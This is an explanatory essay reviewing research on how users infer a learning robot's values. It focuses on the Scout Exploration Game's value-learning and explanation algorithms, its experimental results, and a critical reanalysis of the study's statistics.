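Take a scout with the weights used earlier: 0.40 for time, 0.30 for bombs, 0.20 for exploration and 0.10 for resources. It can switch to a route that saves less time (0.2 lower on that feature) but explores more ground (0.6 higher) and collects slightly more gold (0.1 higher). The switch changes its reward by −0.08 + 0.12 + 0.01 = 0.05, so it switches. A user who has never thought of exploration sees the scout give up time for a little gold. If the scout chooses perfectly, this user has to conclude that

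0.1 × w(resources) ≥ 0.2 × w(time)

or that gold matters at least twice as much as time. In fact it matters a quarter as much. Seeing the scout do this again would only seem to confirm the error. The commanders in the scout game were protected from this particular mistake because the introduction listed all four goals, which nobody may do for the owner of a household robot.

People tend to base their mental model of a robot on what they can see. Beierling, Richter and colleagues (2023), in *What you need to know about a learning robot*, asked ten people without a technical background to train a robot arm to putt a ball into a minigolf hole. The arm showed two strokes at a time, and the participants marked the ones they liked. When they later watched recordings of the session, they talked mostly about visible things like the ball, the cup and the speed of the stroke. They knew that they were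 rating strokes but not how the algorithm used the ratings as rewards. They also thought of learning only as something humanlike. The study was about how the robot learned, not what it valued, but the weights behind a robot's values are no easier to see than its learning algorithm.

People may keep neglecting a relevant feature even when they get complete feedback. *Discussion of "Limits of Learning"* (Bordalo, 2025) describes an experiment by Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024) in which participants knew how rare a disease was and how accurate a test for it was. In each round, they saw a test result, forecast whether the patient was ill, and then learned the answer, whatever they had forecast. They went on neglecting the rarity of the disease for up to 200 rounds. Participants who received no statistics formed more accurate beliefs, possibly because they paid more attention to the outcomes.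 Those with the statistics seem to have had a ready method and not questioned it when they saw the results.

### First impressions

People's pictures of a system depend on the order in which they see the evidence, although under Bayes' rule order makes no difference, because likelihood ratios multiply to the same product in any order. In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) analysed data from 110 students who used an AI system to search 30 cooking videos and check whether kitchen staff were following a set of rules. The system recognised some things well, such as carrots, and others badly, such as pineapples. All participants checked the same rules, but some started with rules that exposed the system's strengths and others with rules that exposed its weaknesses. About half of the participants also saw explanations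 of the system's answers.

Participants who saw the system's weaknesses first later underestimated how well it recognised the things it was good at. They also made fewer mistakes in checking the rules, apparently because they relied more on their own observations. Both effects were modest, and the order accounted for about 6% of the variation. Explanations didn't measurably help participants predict the system's answers, though those who saw them were more confident. With or without explanations, participants were right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

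The study measured beliefs about what a system can do, so it is only indirect evidence about beliefs concerning values. Anchoring on a first impression is also only one possible explanation for its results. The students chose their own searches, so an early disappointment could have changed what they looked at next. The bee experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests how much such choices can matter. Compared with the random order, the misleading order raised the share of one-feature rules by only about 3 percentage points when participants got full feedback, but by 21 points when they learned only about bees they approached. The helpful order did not reliably prevent one-feature rules, which were more common after it (29%) than after the random order (21%).

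### Users who assume the robot thinks as they do

Someone who doesn't know what a robot is trying to achieve may assume that it wants what they would want. The best-documented workplace case concerns the cues a system uses rather than its goals. Tullio, Dey and colleagues (2007), in *How it Works*, followed eight office workers who used screens outside their managers' doors. Each screen showed a computer's estimate of whether the manager could be interrupted. Before the screens arrived, the workers judged this mainly by whether the door was closed and whether they could hear talking, and sometimes by the manager's online calendar. When the researchers asked what information the computer used, talking and the calendar were among the most common answers. The computer detected talking, but it never used the schedule in the calendar.

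When a robot is learning a user's goals, it is harder to detect that the user has wrongly assumed the robot already shares them. If a commander assumes that the scouts share the mission's priorities, that assumption becomes more accurate as the scouts learn, so their later behaviour seems to confirm it even though the commander never tested it. The early rounds could expose the mistake, but the commander has seen the least of the scouts' behaviour at that point.

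### Values that change during the estimate

When a robot's weights change as it learns, old evidence about them becomes less useful. Suppose its weight on one goal rises by 0.02 a round, from 0.25 to 0.55 over sixteen rounds, and each round gives the user a rough reading of the weight with a typical error of 0.2. Averaging all sixteen readings shrinks the random error to 0.2/√16 = 0.05, but the average reflects the weight halfway through the game, which is 0.15 below the current weight. Averaging only the last four cuts this lag to 0.03 but raises the random error to 0.10. Averaging the last six works best, with a typical total error just under 0.10. This is about twice the error the user would have had if the robot's weights had never changed.

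A real user may not know that the weights are changing, and doesn't know how fast, so can't work out how many rounds to use. A scout that ignores gold in round 3 and makes a detour for it in round 10 may look erratic. Liu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people in a learning trap tended to miss changes in the rule. Tullio and colleagues avoided this problem by switching off further learning once the door screens were in use, because otherwise they would have been comparing people's beliefs with a "moving target".

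### Weeks of use in an office and a care centre

The office study lasted six weeks, and Tullio and colleagues interviewed each worker before the screens went up and then four more times, about a week apart. Workers in one building saw only a colour from red to green. Those in the other also saw up to three of the inputs that contributed most to the current estimate, such as keyboard activity.

The workers got better at judging which inputs the computer used, because they dropped many of the wrong ones while still naming about two correct ones at both the beginning and the end. They judged mainly by watching the screens and asking themselves what was plausible, which sometimes misled them. One worker had a conversation in her manager's office, noticed that the colour didn't change, and wrongly concluded that the computer wasn't listening.

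The workers' ideas about how the computer combined its inputs hardly changed. Two thought it followed a list of simple rules, and three thought it compared current activity with an average, which was closest to the truth. Another believed throughout that the manager set the colour by hand. When the interviewer asked why the screen might show red while the manager was free, this worker suggested that the manager "hadn't hit the key" yet. The screens in this worker's building listed the inputs, and the worker took the list as the manager's justification for the colour.

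Showing the inputs made no measurable difference to either kind of belief, although eight people are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Workers usually forgot a newly learned input by the following week. Tullio and colleagues suspect that the lists were too detailed to change anyone's general idea of the system. Explaining how a system works as a whole may be more effective. In *Tell Me More?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012), people who received such an explanation of a music recommender quickly built sound mental models of its reasoning.

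*Dynamics of Mental Models* (Gebellí, Garell and colleagues, 2025) found that people's confidence grew faster than their knowledge when they worked with a real robot. The researchers followed 31 nurses and nursing assistants for five weeks while the robot patrolled patients' rooms in a rehabilitation unit. It sent alerts to their phones if, for example, someone was lying on the floor or a door that should have been open was closed. In repeated questionnaires, the staff answered six multiple-choice questions about what the robot would do, how it detected things and how to handle it, and rated how sure they were of each answer. The researchers distinguished between questions whose answers a person had had a chance to learn and questions whose answers they hadn't. For example, staff couldn't tell how the robot recognised a closed door by watching it, but they could read the explanation if they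 pressed "explain me more" during a closed-door alert.

People who had spent more hours logged in to the robot's app felt they understood more, even about things they could not have learned (a correlation of 0.30), but they scored lower on questions about those things (−0.40). On questions whose answers they could have learned, their sense of understanding rose strongly with use (0.62), while their scores hardly rose (0.10, which could easily be chance).

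The decline should be interpreted cautiously. On questions they had no chance to learn about, staff scored 20% in their first week and 17% after at least a month. Guessing among the five options would also give 20%, so they had little knowledge to lose. The correlations also treat several questionnaires from the same person as if they came from different people, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Staff who asked for an explanation moved out of the "no chance to learn" group for that question, which may have left the less curious staff in it. Gebellí and colleagues suggest another reason for the decline: the robot worked in ways that people didn't intuitively expect, and nothing they saw corrected their guesses.

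The introductory tutorial had a much clearer effect than use did. Among the 19 people who answered questions immediately before and after the tutorial, scores on the points it covered rose from 13% to 42%. The comparison is rough because the effect of use was measured with partly different questions. None of the questions was about how the robot weighed its goals.

### When experience did help

The office workers ruled out some wrong inputs just by watching, probably because an idea about a single input is easy to check. If the computer uses the calendar, the colour should change when a meeting starts. The belief that the manager sets the colour by hand can't be checked this way, because any colour at any time fits it. Beliefs about a robot's values can be of either kind. "The scouts never give up time for gold" is easy to refute, while "the scouts care about the mission, but their sensors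 are poor" can fit almost anything they do.

Feedback that didn't depend on people's choices also helped. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, 72% to 84% of participants with full feedback learned the correct rule without any explanation. The minigolf participants' ideas about robot training also came closer to the real procedure after the session, although they had already heard that training was based on their ratings. A robot could approximate full feedback by simulating a rejected plan and showing the user what would have happened.

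Users can also look for the missing evidence themselves. *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults in an approach-avoid task* (Liquin and Gopnik, 2022) reports that preschoolers and young schoolchildren explored more than adults in a learning-trap task and learned its true structure better. Exploring in such a task can lead to greater losses than playing safe. A commander who approves a doubtful route just to see what the scout will do accepts the same kind of risk, and commanders have little reason to do this when a mission has a deadline.

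## How the robots in the Scout Exploration Game learn values and explain themselves

The scouts choose routes, interpret the commander's replies and tell the commander about their plans. How they do each of these affects what the commander can learn from them. Yuan and colleagues built the Scout Exploration Game so that they could change what the scouts say about their plans and keep the rest the same.

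The game runs in a web browser on a map of 20 by 20 tiles. The three scouts start in the bottom right corner and have to reach the upper left. They always get there, so games differ in how well the scouts serve the four goals (time, bombs, exploration and resources) on the way.

Each commander gets one of seven missions at random. Four missions have a single dominant goal, two have two equally important goals, and in one everything except resources matters. The mission's percentages stay on the commander's screen during play, but the scouts never see them. Only the scouts can explore the map.

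The commander isn't allowed to give the scouts the percentages directly. This rule is artificial, since entering four numbers would be easy, but it represents work in which people can't state their priorities so precisely. Yuan and colleagues argue that people's needs are often too varied to program in advance, and that people and machines may represent them differently. In *Aiming to Enhance Human-robot Collaboration with AI* (2023), an account of the project by the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), Yixin Zhu, who helped supervise the project, contrasts the scouts with "passive" machines, which people could inspect but whose later decisions weren't affected by what people understood.

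### One round

At the start of each round, the scouts sense the tiles around them and update their shared map. They then plan routes for the whole team, and each of the three scouts proposes one route, with an explanation if the commander is in a group that receives explanations. The commander accepts or rejects each route separately, so there are eight possible replies.

The scouts then revise their weights and move. If the commander accepts a route, the scout follows it as far as unexpected obstacles allow. If the commander rejects it, the scout makes a new plan with the revised weights and carries it out without asking again. Yuan and colleagues wanted to prevent the commander from effectively controlling the scouts remotely by rejecting routes until the right one appeared. To keep communication efficient, the scouts make proposals only when they need to and otherwise move on their own.

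After replying, the commander rates how satisfying the latest proposals and explanations were, and in every second round also sets the four sliders. The scouts use the ratings to choose later explanations, but they never receive the slider answers, so they would not respond if a commander set gold to 70% when they had it at 5%.

### How the scouts choose a plan

The scouts score plans with the weighted sum R = w · f. A plan here is a set of three routes, one per scout, and its features describe how far the team will have achieved each goal by the end of the game. Because much of the map is hidden, the planning program draws N possible versions of it, simulates the plan on each and averages the results:

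f̄(plan) = (1/N) × [f(plan, map 1) + … + f(plan, map N)]

It then picks the plan with the highest w · f̄. Three scouts have (20 × 20)³, or 64 million, possible team plans by Yuan and colleagues' formula, so the program compares only a shortlist.

The score applies to the whole team's plan, so one scout's route can reveal little about the weights. A scout may walk past a suspicious device because another scout is about to investigate it. A commander who judges each route separately could easily conclude that the scouts give no weight to bombs.

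The scouts also keep only a single best estimate of each weight, with no measure of its uncertainty. This is enough for choosing plans, because the reward is a weighted sum. But their starting weights of 0.25 are the same as the weights they would have after learning that all four goals mattered equally.

### What the scouts learn from an acceptance

To interpret a reply, the scouts compare the shortlisted team plans that include the proposed route (with features f₊) with those that don't (with features f₋). They model the commander as a noisily rational chooser with reliability β, for whom accepting is worth w · f₊ and rejecting is worth w · f₋, and use this model to calculate the probability of an acceptance, P(accept). The published formula adds up the features of all the plans in each group, so a group with more plans gets larger totals. The example below has one plan in each group.

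The scouts then adjust their weights to make the reply they received more probable. They do this by *gradient ascent*, which means taking a step in the direction that raises the logarithm of the probability fastest. After an acceptance, the step is

new w = w + η β (1 − P(accept)) (f₊ − f₋)

and after a rejection it is

new w = w − η β P(accept) (f₊ − f₋)

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. An acceptance moves weight towards the goals that the route serves better than the alternative does. A surprising reply moves the weights further than an expected one.

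Suppose a scout proposes a fast route that bypasses a suspicious device. In the order time, bombs, exploration and resources, the team's features are (0.8, 0.2, 0.5, 0.1) with this route and (0.4, 0.6, 0.5, 0.1) without it. These numbers are invented. At equal weights both plans score 0.40, so the scouts consider acceptance and rejection equally likely. With β = 1 and η = 0.5, an acceptance changes the weights by

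0.5 × 1 × 0.5 × (0.4, −0.4, 0, 0) = (0.1, −0.1, 0, 0)

and the new weights are (0.35, 0.15, 0.25, 0.25). A rejection would have produced (0.15, 0.35, 0.25, 0.25). The table shows what happens if the commander accepts the same trade-off again.

| | Time | Bombs | Exploration | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| After one acceptance | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
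| After two | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| After three | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The third acceptance would push the weight on bombs slightly below zero. The algorithm doesn't allow negative weights and requires the four weights to sum to 1, so it uses the nearest permitted set, which also slightly lowers the weights on the other goals. When the commander judges three routes at once, the scouts add up the steps from all three replies.

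After the first acceptance, the scouts rank bombs last. The two plans were identical on exploration and resources, so the reply contained no information about either, and those goals overtook bombs only because bombs lost weight. This can happen even when the commander replies correctly. If the mission is 40% time, 30% bombs, 20% exploration and 10% resources, the fast route is worth 0.49 and the alternative 0.45, so the commander should accept, but the scouts then rank the second most important goal last. A commander who assumes that a correct reply always improves the scouts' ranking will misjudge their values at this point, and later replies have to correct the ranking.

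### Replies as lessons

The scouts also assume that the commander is trying to teach them. Yuan and colleagues compare this with ordinary conversation, where a person who likes warm coffee probably doesn't like it hot, or they would have used that word. A listener learns from the words someone chose and from the ones they could have chosen instead. The scouts apply this to the eight possible replies. They calculate what each one would have taught them and assume that the commander tends to pick the reply that brings their weights closest to the mission's:

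q(m) is proportional to exp(−β₂ ‖w + η g(m) − w*‖²)

Here m is a reply, g(m) is the direction in which it would move the weights, w* is the mission's true weights, and β₂ sets how reliably the commander picks the best lesson. The double bars measure the distance between two sets of weights. The scouts don't know w*, so they substitute the weights that the ordinary update has just given them. The full update is then

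new w = w + η g(m) + 2β₂η² (g(m) − ḡ)

where ḡ is the average of g over all possible replies, each counted according to its probability q. The last term is the addition. It moves the weights further in whatever way the actual reply differed from this average.

With a single proposal, as in the example, there are two possible replies. For acceptance, g is (0.2, −0.2, 0, 0), and for rejection it is (−0.2, 0.2, 0, 0). If β₂ = 1, the probability q of acceptance is 0.52 and ḡ is about (0.008, −0.008, 0, 0). The extra term is about (0.096, −0.096, 0, 0), which takes the weights to roughly (0.45, 0.05, 0.25, 0.25), so one acceptance now moves them as far as two did before.

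This speeds up learning when the commander teaches well. But to choose the best lesson, a commander has to know the scouts' current weights (w in the formula) and their rule for ordinary updates. Commanders who receive no explanations have to infer those weights from the proposals, so the assumption suits them least. The scouts can't recognise a bad lesson either, because their substitute for the true weights comes from the same reply. They would change their weights just as much if the commander had misread the map and accepted the route by mistake.

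### Why the scouts propose their best plan

A program that learns by asking questions usually picks the question whose answer it expects to learn most from. *Learning How and Why* (Edmonds, 2021), a dissertation by one of the game's designers, describes an earlier version of the game in which the scouts did something close to this. They calculated how much the reply to each candidate plan would change their weights on average, and proposed the plan with the largest expected change if that change passed a threshold.

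In the 2022 version, the scouts propose the plan that scores highest under their current weights. Yuan and colleagues made this choice because the most informative proposal is usually the one the scouts are least certain about. Proposing it could make them seem unreliable and give the commander a false idea of their values.

Suppose, for example, that the scouts currently give bombs a weight of 0.26 and time a weight of 0.24. They slightly prefer to investigate the device, but they rate the two plans so closely that the commander's reply about the fast route would still teach them a good deal. If they proposed the fast route to learn from that reply, the commander would naturally think that they put time before bombs.

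The best-plan rule therefore makes the proposals more trustworthy evidence for a commander who sees only the proposals. Each set of three routes scored at least as high as every other team plan on the shortlist, so each rejected plan gives the commander a half-space constraint on the robots' values. If bombs are the mission's top priority and none of the three routes includes a suspicious device, the commander can see that something is wrong and correct it. Yuan and colleagues expected proposals to work this way.

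The commander sees only the winning plan, so to use the constraints they would have to guess which other plans were on the shortlist and how each would have affected time, ground covered and gold. The rule also doesn't favour routes that would settle the commander's doubts. If the same routes are best whether time or exploration comes first, the scouts will keep proposing them, and the commander is in the same position as someone watching the delivery robot take another two-step detour. There is also a small delay, because the proposals use the weights from before the commander's latest reply, while the moves that follow use the revised ones.

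### From a cooking robot to the scouts' explanations

The scouts' explanations grew out of earlier work by some of the same researchers. In *Joint Mind Modeling for Explanation Generation in Complex Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (Gao, Gong and colleagues, 2020), people made apple juice with a robot in a simulated kitchen. The robot had a complete plan of the task and inferred the person's plan from their movements. When the two plans probably didn't match, the robot told the person what each of them should be doing and showed pictures of the kitchen before and after the action.

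Among the 27 people analysed, those who received these explanations finished their first order faster than those who received none, although the overall test across the three groups was not significant. There was no measurable difference on the second order. One round of practice was apparently enough to learn the steps, which are much easier to see than a set of weights.

*Bidirectional Mental State Alignment for Human-Machine Collaboration* (Gao, 2022) presents the scout game as the culmination of this line of work. The cooking robot treated its own plan as correct and had no need to learn the person's priorities, whereas the scouts have to learn theirs from the commander. But the cooking robot explained itself when it detected a mismatch between its plan and the person's. The scouts keep track of the map, the mission's likely weights and the commander's preferences about explanations,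 but not what the commander thinks the scouts value, so they can't notice a particular misconception and address it.

The program that writes their explanations works from templates, sentences with gaps that the researchers prepared in advance. Each template has labels for properties such as whether it mentions an alternative. According to Edmonds, the program goes through four steps each time:

1. It fills the gaps in every template with information about the current situation.
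2. It predicts how satisfied the commander would be with each resulting explanation.
3. It subtracts a preset cost from each prediction.
4. It shows the explanation with the highest result.

For example, suppose a long explanation has a predicted rating of 4.2 and a penalty of 0.6, and a short one has a predicted rating of 3.9 and a penalty of 0.1. The program subtracts each penalty from the rating and shows the short explanation, which scores 3.8 to the long one's 3.6. The predictions come from a *hidden Markov model*, a statistical model of something that changes over time and can be observed only indirectly. Here, that is the commander's taste in explanations, which the program estimates from the ratings.

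The program also has shortened versions of its templates for messages the commander has already seen. Yuan and colleagues took this idea from research on how gestures develop. Some chimpanzees start play by raising an arm to hit a partner, and over time the raised arm alone becomes an invitation to play. Similarly, a commander who has read a full sentence several times may need only part of it.

A commander's satisfaction with an explanation may not reliably show whether it told them what they needed to know. The planning program supplies the facts, and the ratings mainly affect how the scouts present them. But a template that leaves out the alternative also leaves out information. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* found that people's ratings of explanations had little to do with how well they could predict a system's behavior. The scouts could therefore come to favor a highly rated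 explanation over one that would have corrected a mistake.

Some explanations also help commanders understand what their reply will teach the scouts. In an example from Edmonds, the scouts propose to keep moving despite a suspicious area "if we want to find a path" as soon as possible. Accepting the proposal raises the weight on time, while rejecting it lowers that weight and raises the weights on bombs and exploration. The commander can tell from the word "if" which priority they would be endorsing, which they couldn't tell from a line on the map.

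### What the three groups saw

All commanders saw a legend of the icons, their mission's percentages, the map with the proposed routes, the running score for each goal and the scouts' current status. The scouts learned and planned the same way in every group, and only the text that came with the proposals differed.

| Group | Text beside each proposal | Separate explanation panel |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal-only | Which scout proposes which route | None |
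| Brief explanation | The same, plus one main benefit of the route | None |
| Full explanation | The same as in the brief group | Gains and costs of the plan, and how the scouts' values were changing |

A typical brief explanation added that the route was "in the top 1% of sampled trajectories when saving time". This gives the commander a comparison they could hardly make themselves, since they can't see the other trajectories. But it leaves out what the scouts gave up. If a route was among the fastest and also passed every gold brick on the map, the commander would learn little from its speed about how the scouts weigh time against gold.

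The full version gave both sides of the trade-off. In one example, a scout "wants to save more time at the cost of" exploring the map and collecting resources. This suggests that the scout values time above exploration and above resources, which are two of the six pairs of goals that count towards Kendall's tau. It doesn't prove either ranking, because a large saving of time can outweigh a small loss of resources even if resources have the higher weight. The sentence also doesn't mention bombs, so the commander needs other explanations or proposals to rank them.

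Yuan and colleagues write that the full explanations also covered "the dynamics of their values", meaning changes in how important the scouts considered each goal. They don't specify in the article whether the current weights appeared as numbers. If they did, a commander could have copied them onto the sliders without understanding any of the routes. If the scouts described the changes only in words, the commander still had to estimate all four weights from what they had read over several rounds.

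## What the Scout Exploration Game found about explanation and interaction alone

Commanders who saw only the scouts' proposals judged the scouts' values about as well at the end of the game as at the beginning. Those who also read explanations improved, and those who read full explanations judged best. But the scouts also learned the mission better when they explained themselves, which makes the commanders' results harder to interpret.

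### Who played and whose results counted

Yuan and colleagues recruited undergraduates through psychology departments at two University of California campuses and gave them course credit. Before playing, students had to answer every question correctly on a multiple-choice test about the rules and the screen. They could retake it once. The 167 who passed had already been randomly assigned to the three groups.

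| | Proposal-only | Brief explanation | Full explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the test on the rules | 56 | 53 | 58 | 167 |
| Also passed attention checks | 49 | 47 | 52 | 148 |
| Left after removal of outliers | 45 | 45 | 45 | 135 |
| Average rounds played | 15.4 | 16.4 | 16.2 | |
| Average minutes played | 20.8 | 22.5 | 32.3 | |

The attention checks removed similar numbers of people from each group, but the outlier rule removed four from the proposal-only group, two from the brief group and seven from the full group. The rule excluded anyone whose alignment score, at any point in the game, fell outside the middle half of the scores by more than 1.5 times the width of that middle half.

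This rule is common, but with Kendall's tau it can favour a group that is doing well, because tau can't go above 1. Suppose the middle half of one group's scores runs from 0.33 to 0.67. The limits are then −0.17 and 1.17, so the rule can exclude very low scores but no high ones. If the middle half runs from −0.33 to 0.33, the limits are −1.33 and 1.33, and the rule excludes nobody. If the seven people removed from the full group had averaged −0.33 and the other 45 had averaged 0.5, the average for all 52 would have been 0.39. These scores are invented and the real effect may be much smaller, but a reanalysis should begin by putting the 13 outliers back.

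### What the commanders learned about the scouts

Each commander's score is Kendall's tau between their slider answers and the scouts' current ranking. Because the games varied in length, Yuan and colleagues lined up the answers by the share of the game completed. The next table compares scores at the beginning and end of the game. The t value is the average gain divided by its standard error, and p is the probability of a result at least this far from zero if there were no real gain. The numbers of people follow from the degrees of freedom that Yuan and colleagues report.

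| Group | People compared | t | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal-only | 39 | 0.286 | 0.776 |
| Brief explanation | 45 | 3.272 | 0.002 |
| Full explanation | 40 | 2.810 | 0.007 |

A gain can be statistically significant in one group but not in another even if both groups gained the same amount, so direct comparisons between the groups are better evidence of a difference. Yuan and colleagues report differences between the groups from the halfway point onwards, and their t values can be converted into standard deviations to show how large those differences were.

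| Difference in commanders' scores | At 50% of the game | At 75% | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ahead of proposal-only | 0.90 (p < 0.001) | 0.95 (p < 0.001) | 1.10 (p < 0.001) |
| Full ahead of brief | 0.50 (p = 0.019) | 0.47 (p = 0.030) | 0.47 (p = 0.031) |
| Brief ahead of proposal-only | not significant | not significant | 0.48 (p = 0.026) |

If the scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 1.10 means a random commander from the full group would outscore a random one from the proposal-only group about 78% of the time. For a difference of 0.47, the figure is about 63%.

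The advantage of full explanations over proposals alone is therefore large and hard to attribute to chance. The evidence for the other differences is weaker. Yuan and colleagues used a threshold of 0.05 for every test, but because there are three pairs of groups to compare, a cautious analyst would lower it to about 0.017 (the Bonferroni correction). None of the p values in the last two rows is below that stricter threshold.

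The full group finished ahead of the brief group, but its improvement during the game was no clearer than the brief group's. One possible reason is that commanders first set the sliders after reading some explanations. The study did not measure what they believed before that, so the starting score may already include part of the benefit of full explanations.

The full group's scores levelled off about halfway through the game, and the brief group's about three-quarters of the way through. In a later summary, BIGAI wrote that users could form accurate perceptions of the scouts' values about halfway into the game. That timing applies only to the group with full explanations, and scores can level off without being high.

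### What the scouts learned from the commanders

The scouts' estimates of the mission improved in all three groups, but by much less in the proposal-only group (t = 2.85, p = 0.007) than in the brief (t = 10.15) and full groups (t = 11.45). The average tau between the scouts' ranking and the mission's was 0.2 with proposals only, 0.4 with brief explanations and 0.5 with full ones. Ignoring ties, the scouts had about 60%, 70% and 75% of the pairs of goals in the right order. The differences between groups appeared within the first quarter of the game and lasted until the end. The brief and full groups did not differ significantly.

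The scouts used the same learning algorithm in every group, so the explanations must have affected their learning by changing which routes the commanders accepted. The commanders could have made these choices without understanding the scouts' values. For example, a commander who reads that a route is among the fastest available can accept it because the mission puts time first, without knowing how the scouts rank time.

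That would also explain why full explanations improved the commanders' estimates but didn't measurably improve the scouts' learning. Yuan and colleagues suggest two other reasons. The commanders may have been too busy with three scouts and a map to use the extra detail in their replies, or the eight possible replies may have been too coarse for the detail to help, since a limited understanding may be enough to find the best one.

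### Trust

After every fifth round, or about three times a game, the commanders also rated their confidence in the scouts and how likely the scouts' actions were to cause harm. Yuan and colleagues found no significant differences between the groups. They note that the scouts always reached their destination and were unlikely to make catastrophic mistakes, so explanations may have had little to add. They also suggest that trust depends partly on a robot's social intelligence, which a short game may not reveal.

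Two later works on trust partly support the first suggestion. Bhat, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, ran two experiments with 54 people in total. Each player searched buildings for gunmen while a robot recommended whether to wait for an armoured escort, which took longer but prevented injury. In the first experiment, the robot began with a good estimate of what people typically want, and adapting to the individual player made no difference to trust. In the second, it began with no such estimate, and players trusted it more when it learned and adopted their trade-off between health and time.

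Low stakes may explain why the groups that received explanations did not trust the scouts more. The second experiment might suggest that they would, since the scouts also began without any estimate of the mission and learned it better when they gave explanations. In simulations for *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), a mismatch between the robot's values and the person's reduced trust only when the risk was high. A scout that misses a gold brick does little harm, but a bad recommendation in the search game can get the player shot.

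The lack of a significant difference in trust between the groups may itself be a problem. Scouts in the proposal-only group ordered only about 60% of the pairs correctly, so their commanders had good reason to trust them less than the other commanders trusted theirs. If they trusted them just as much, their trust didn't reflect the scouts' performance. But a nonsignificant difference doesn't show that the groups trusted their scouts equally.

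### Commanders who simply report the mission

The commanders' scores are hard to interpret mainly because a commander could do well by copying the mission's percentages onto the sliders. Suppose the mission ranks bombs first, then time, exploration and resources, and a commander enters this ranking every time. If the scouts rank time first, then exploration, resources and bombs, the commander's tau is 0. If the scouts later rank bombs first, then time, resources and exploration, the commander's tau rises to 0.67 because the scouts have learned.

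The wording of the question makes this answer more tempting. Users set the sliders to show what they thought the scouts believed the commander's values to be. This is a sensible question because the scouts act on that belief, but someone asked what a cooperative learner believes about a list of numbers may reasonably give the numbers themselves.

If every commander did this, each commander's score would equal the scouts' score for learning the mission. The table below shows the average scores that copying would produce, based on the scouts' reported scores.

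| | Proposal-only | Brief explanation | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scouts' tau with the mission | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Commanders' average tau if all copy the mission | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Commanders' average tau if half copy and half guess | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

So copying alone could put the full group 0.3 ahead of the proposal-only group, even if the explanations taught users nothing about the scouts' values.

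However, several results don't fit the idea that everyone copied the mission. In the proposal-only group, the scouts' scores improved significantly. The commanders' scores would have improved too if they had all copied the mission, but they didn't detectably improve. Yuan and colleagues also found that the scouts' scores differed between groups after a quarter of the game, more clearly than at any later point they tested, but they report differences in the commanders' scores only from the halfway point.

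A mixture of copying and guessing is harder to exclude, because the explanations may have changed how many people copied. A commander who reads that the scouts are giving more weight to bombs, as the mission demands, may decide that the scouts have understood the mission and enter its percentages from then on. Suppose 20% of the proposal-only group, 50% of the brief group and 80% of the full group copied, and everyone else guessed. The groups' averages would be 0.04, 0.20 and 0.40, the same ranking Yuan and colleagues found. The commanders who copied would have learned correctly that the scouts were on the right track, but they couldn't have said where the scouts were still wrong, which they needed to know to correct them.

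Copying accounts less well for the difference between the full and brief explanation groups. The scouts' scores in those groups were 0.5 and 0.4, so if everyone in both groups copied, the commanders' averages would differ by only 0.1. The actual difference was about half a standard deviation, which would equal 0.1 only if the standard deviation were about 0.2. That is small for a score that usually moves in steps of 0.33. Unless people in the full group copied more often, some of their advantage probably came from knowing more about the scouts.

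A fairly direct way to separate copying from understanding is to look only at pairs of goals that the scouts currently rank in the opposite order from the mission. Someone who understands the scouts gets these pairs right, while someone who copies the mission gets them all wrong. About 40% of pairs would qualify in the proposal-only group (roughly two and a half per answer) and 25% in the full group (roughly one and a half). If the full group did better on these pairs too, copying couldn't be the reason.

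In the original experiment, the explanations affected the scouts' weights as well as the commanders' information about them. A new experiment could remove this problem by recording a set of games and showing the same recordings to new participants, some with explanations and some without. Both groups would be judging scouts with identical weights at every moment.

### What equal weights do to the scores

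Kendall's tau requires a ranking, and the scouts begin without one because all four of their weights are 0.25. A commander who correctly recognises this and leaves every slider at 25% can't receive a good score for it. In a common version of tau that allows for ties,

tau = (C − D) / √((6 − T₁)(6 − T₂))

where C and D are the numbers of pairs on which the two rankings agree and disagree, and T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of tied pairs in each. When all four weights are equal, all six pairs are tied and the formula divides zero by zero. A different version, which always divides by 6, gives a score of 0.

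Equal slider settings may be one reason the start-to-end comparison includes only 39 people from the proposal-only group and 40 from the full group. The same problem should have affected the scouts' first scores in every game, but their comparison includes all 45 games in each group. Either the scouts' first score came after their first update, or the calculation put equal weights in some order. If it used the order in which the goals were listed, the starting score would depend partly on which mission the commander received.

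After a few replies the weights separate, but often only slightly. Suppose the mission gives bombs 70% and the other goals 10% each, and the scouts have learned this almost perfectly, with weights of 0.700 for bombs, 0.101 for time, 0.100 for exploration and 0.099 for resources. A commander who sets the sliders to 70, 9, 10 and 11 has a very accurate estimate of the scouts' weights. But the commander ranks three pairs of goals correctly and three incorrectly, so tau is 0. Entering the mission's own percentages would give a tau of 3/√(6 × 3) = 0.71.

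The same problem lowers the scouts' scores. With this mission, they would score 0.71 for weights that are almost exactly right, and could score higher only by also producing exact ties. An average tau of 0.5 may therefore reflect better learning than it suggests. The size of the effect depends on the mission. With a single tied pair, an otherwise perfect ranking scores 5/√(5 × 6) = 0.91.

Since each commander got a random mission, ties should mostly add noise and make real differences between the groups harder to detect. But with seven missions and 45 people per group, only six or seven people in each group had any given mission, so some imbalance is likely. Ties can also favour the groups with explanations. If the scouts learned less in the proposal-only group, their weights may have stayed closer together, which would have made their ranking harder to guess and more likely to change between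 rounds.

### Can interaction correct a misconception?

Yuan and colleagues conclude that without informative explanations "certain misconceptions cannot be eliminated even with continuous interaction". In the published article and in Gao's dissertation, the sentence adds that this leads to slower value alignment. *Communicative Learning* (Yuan, 2022), a dissertation that includes the same experiment, leaves out that ending. Slower alignment is a much weaker claim, because a misconception that can be eliminated also slows alignment if it takes a hundred rounds to disappear.

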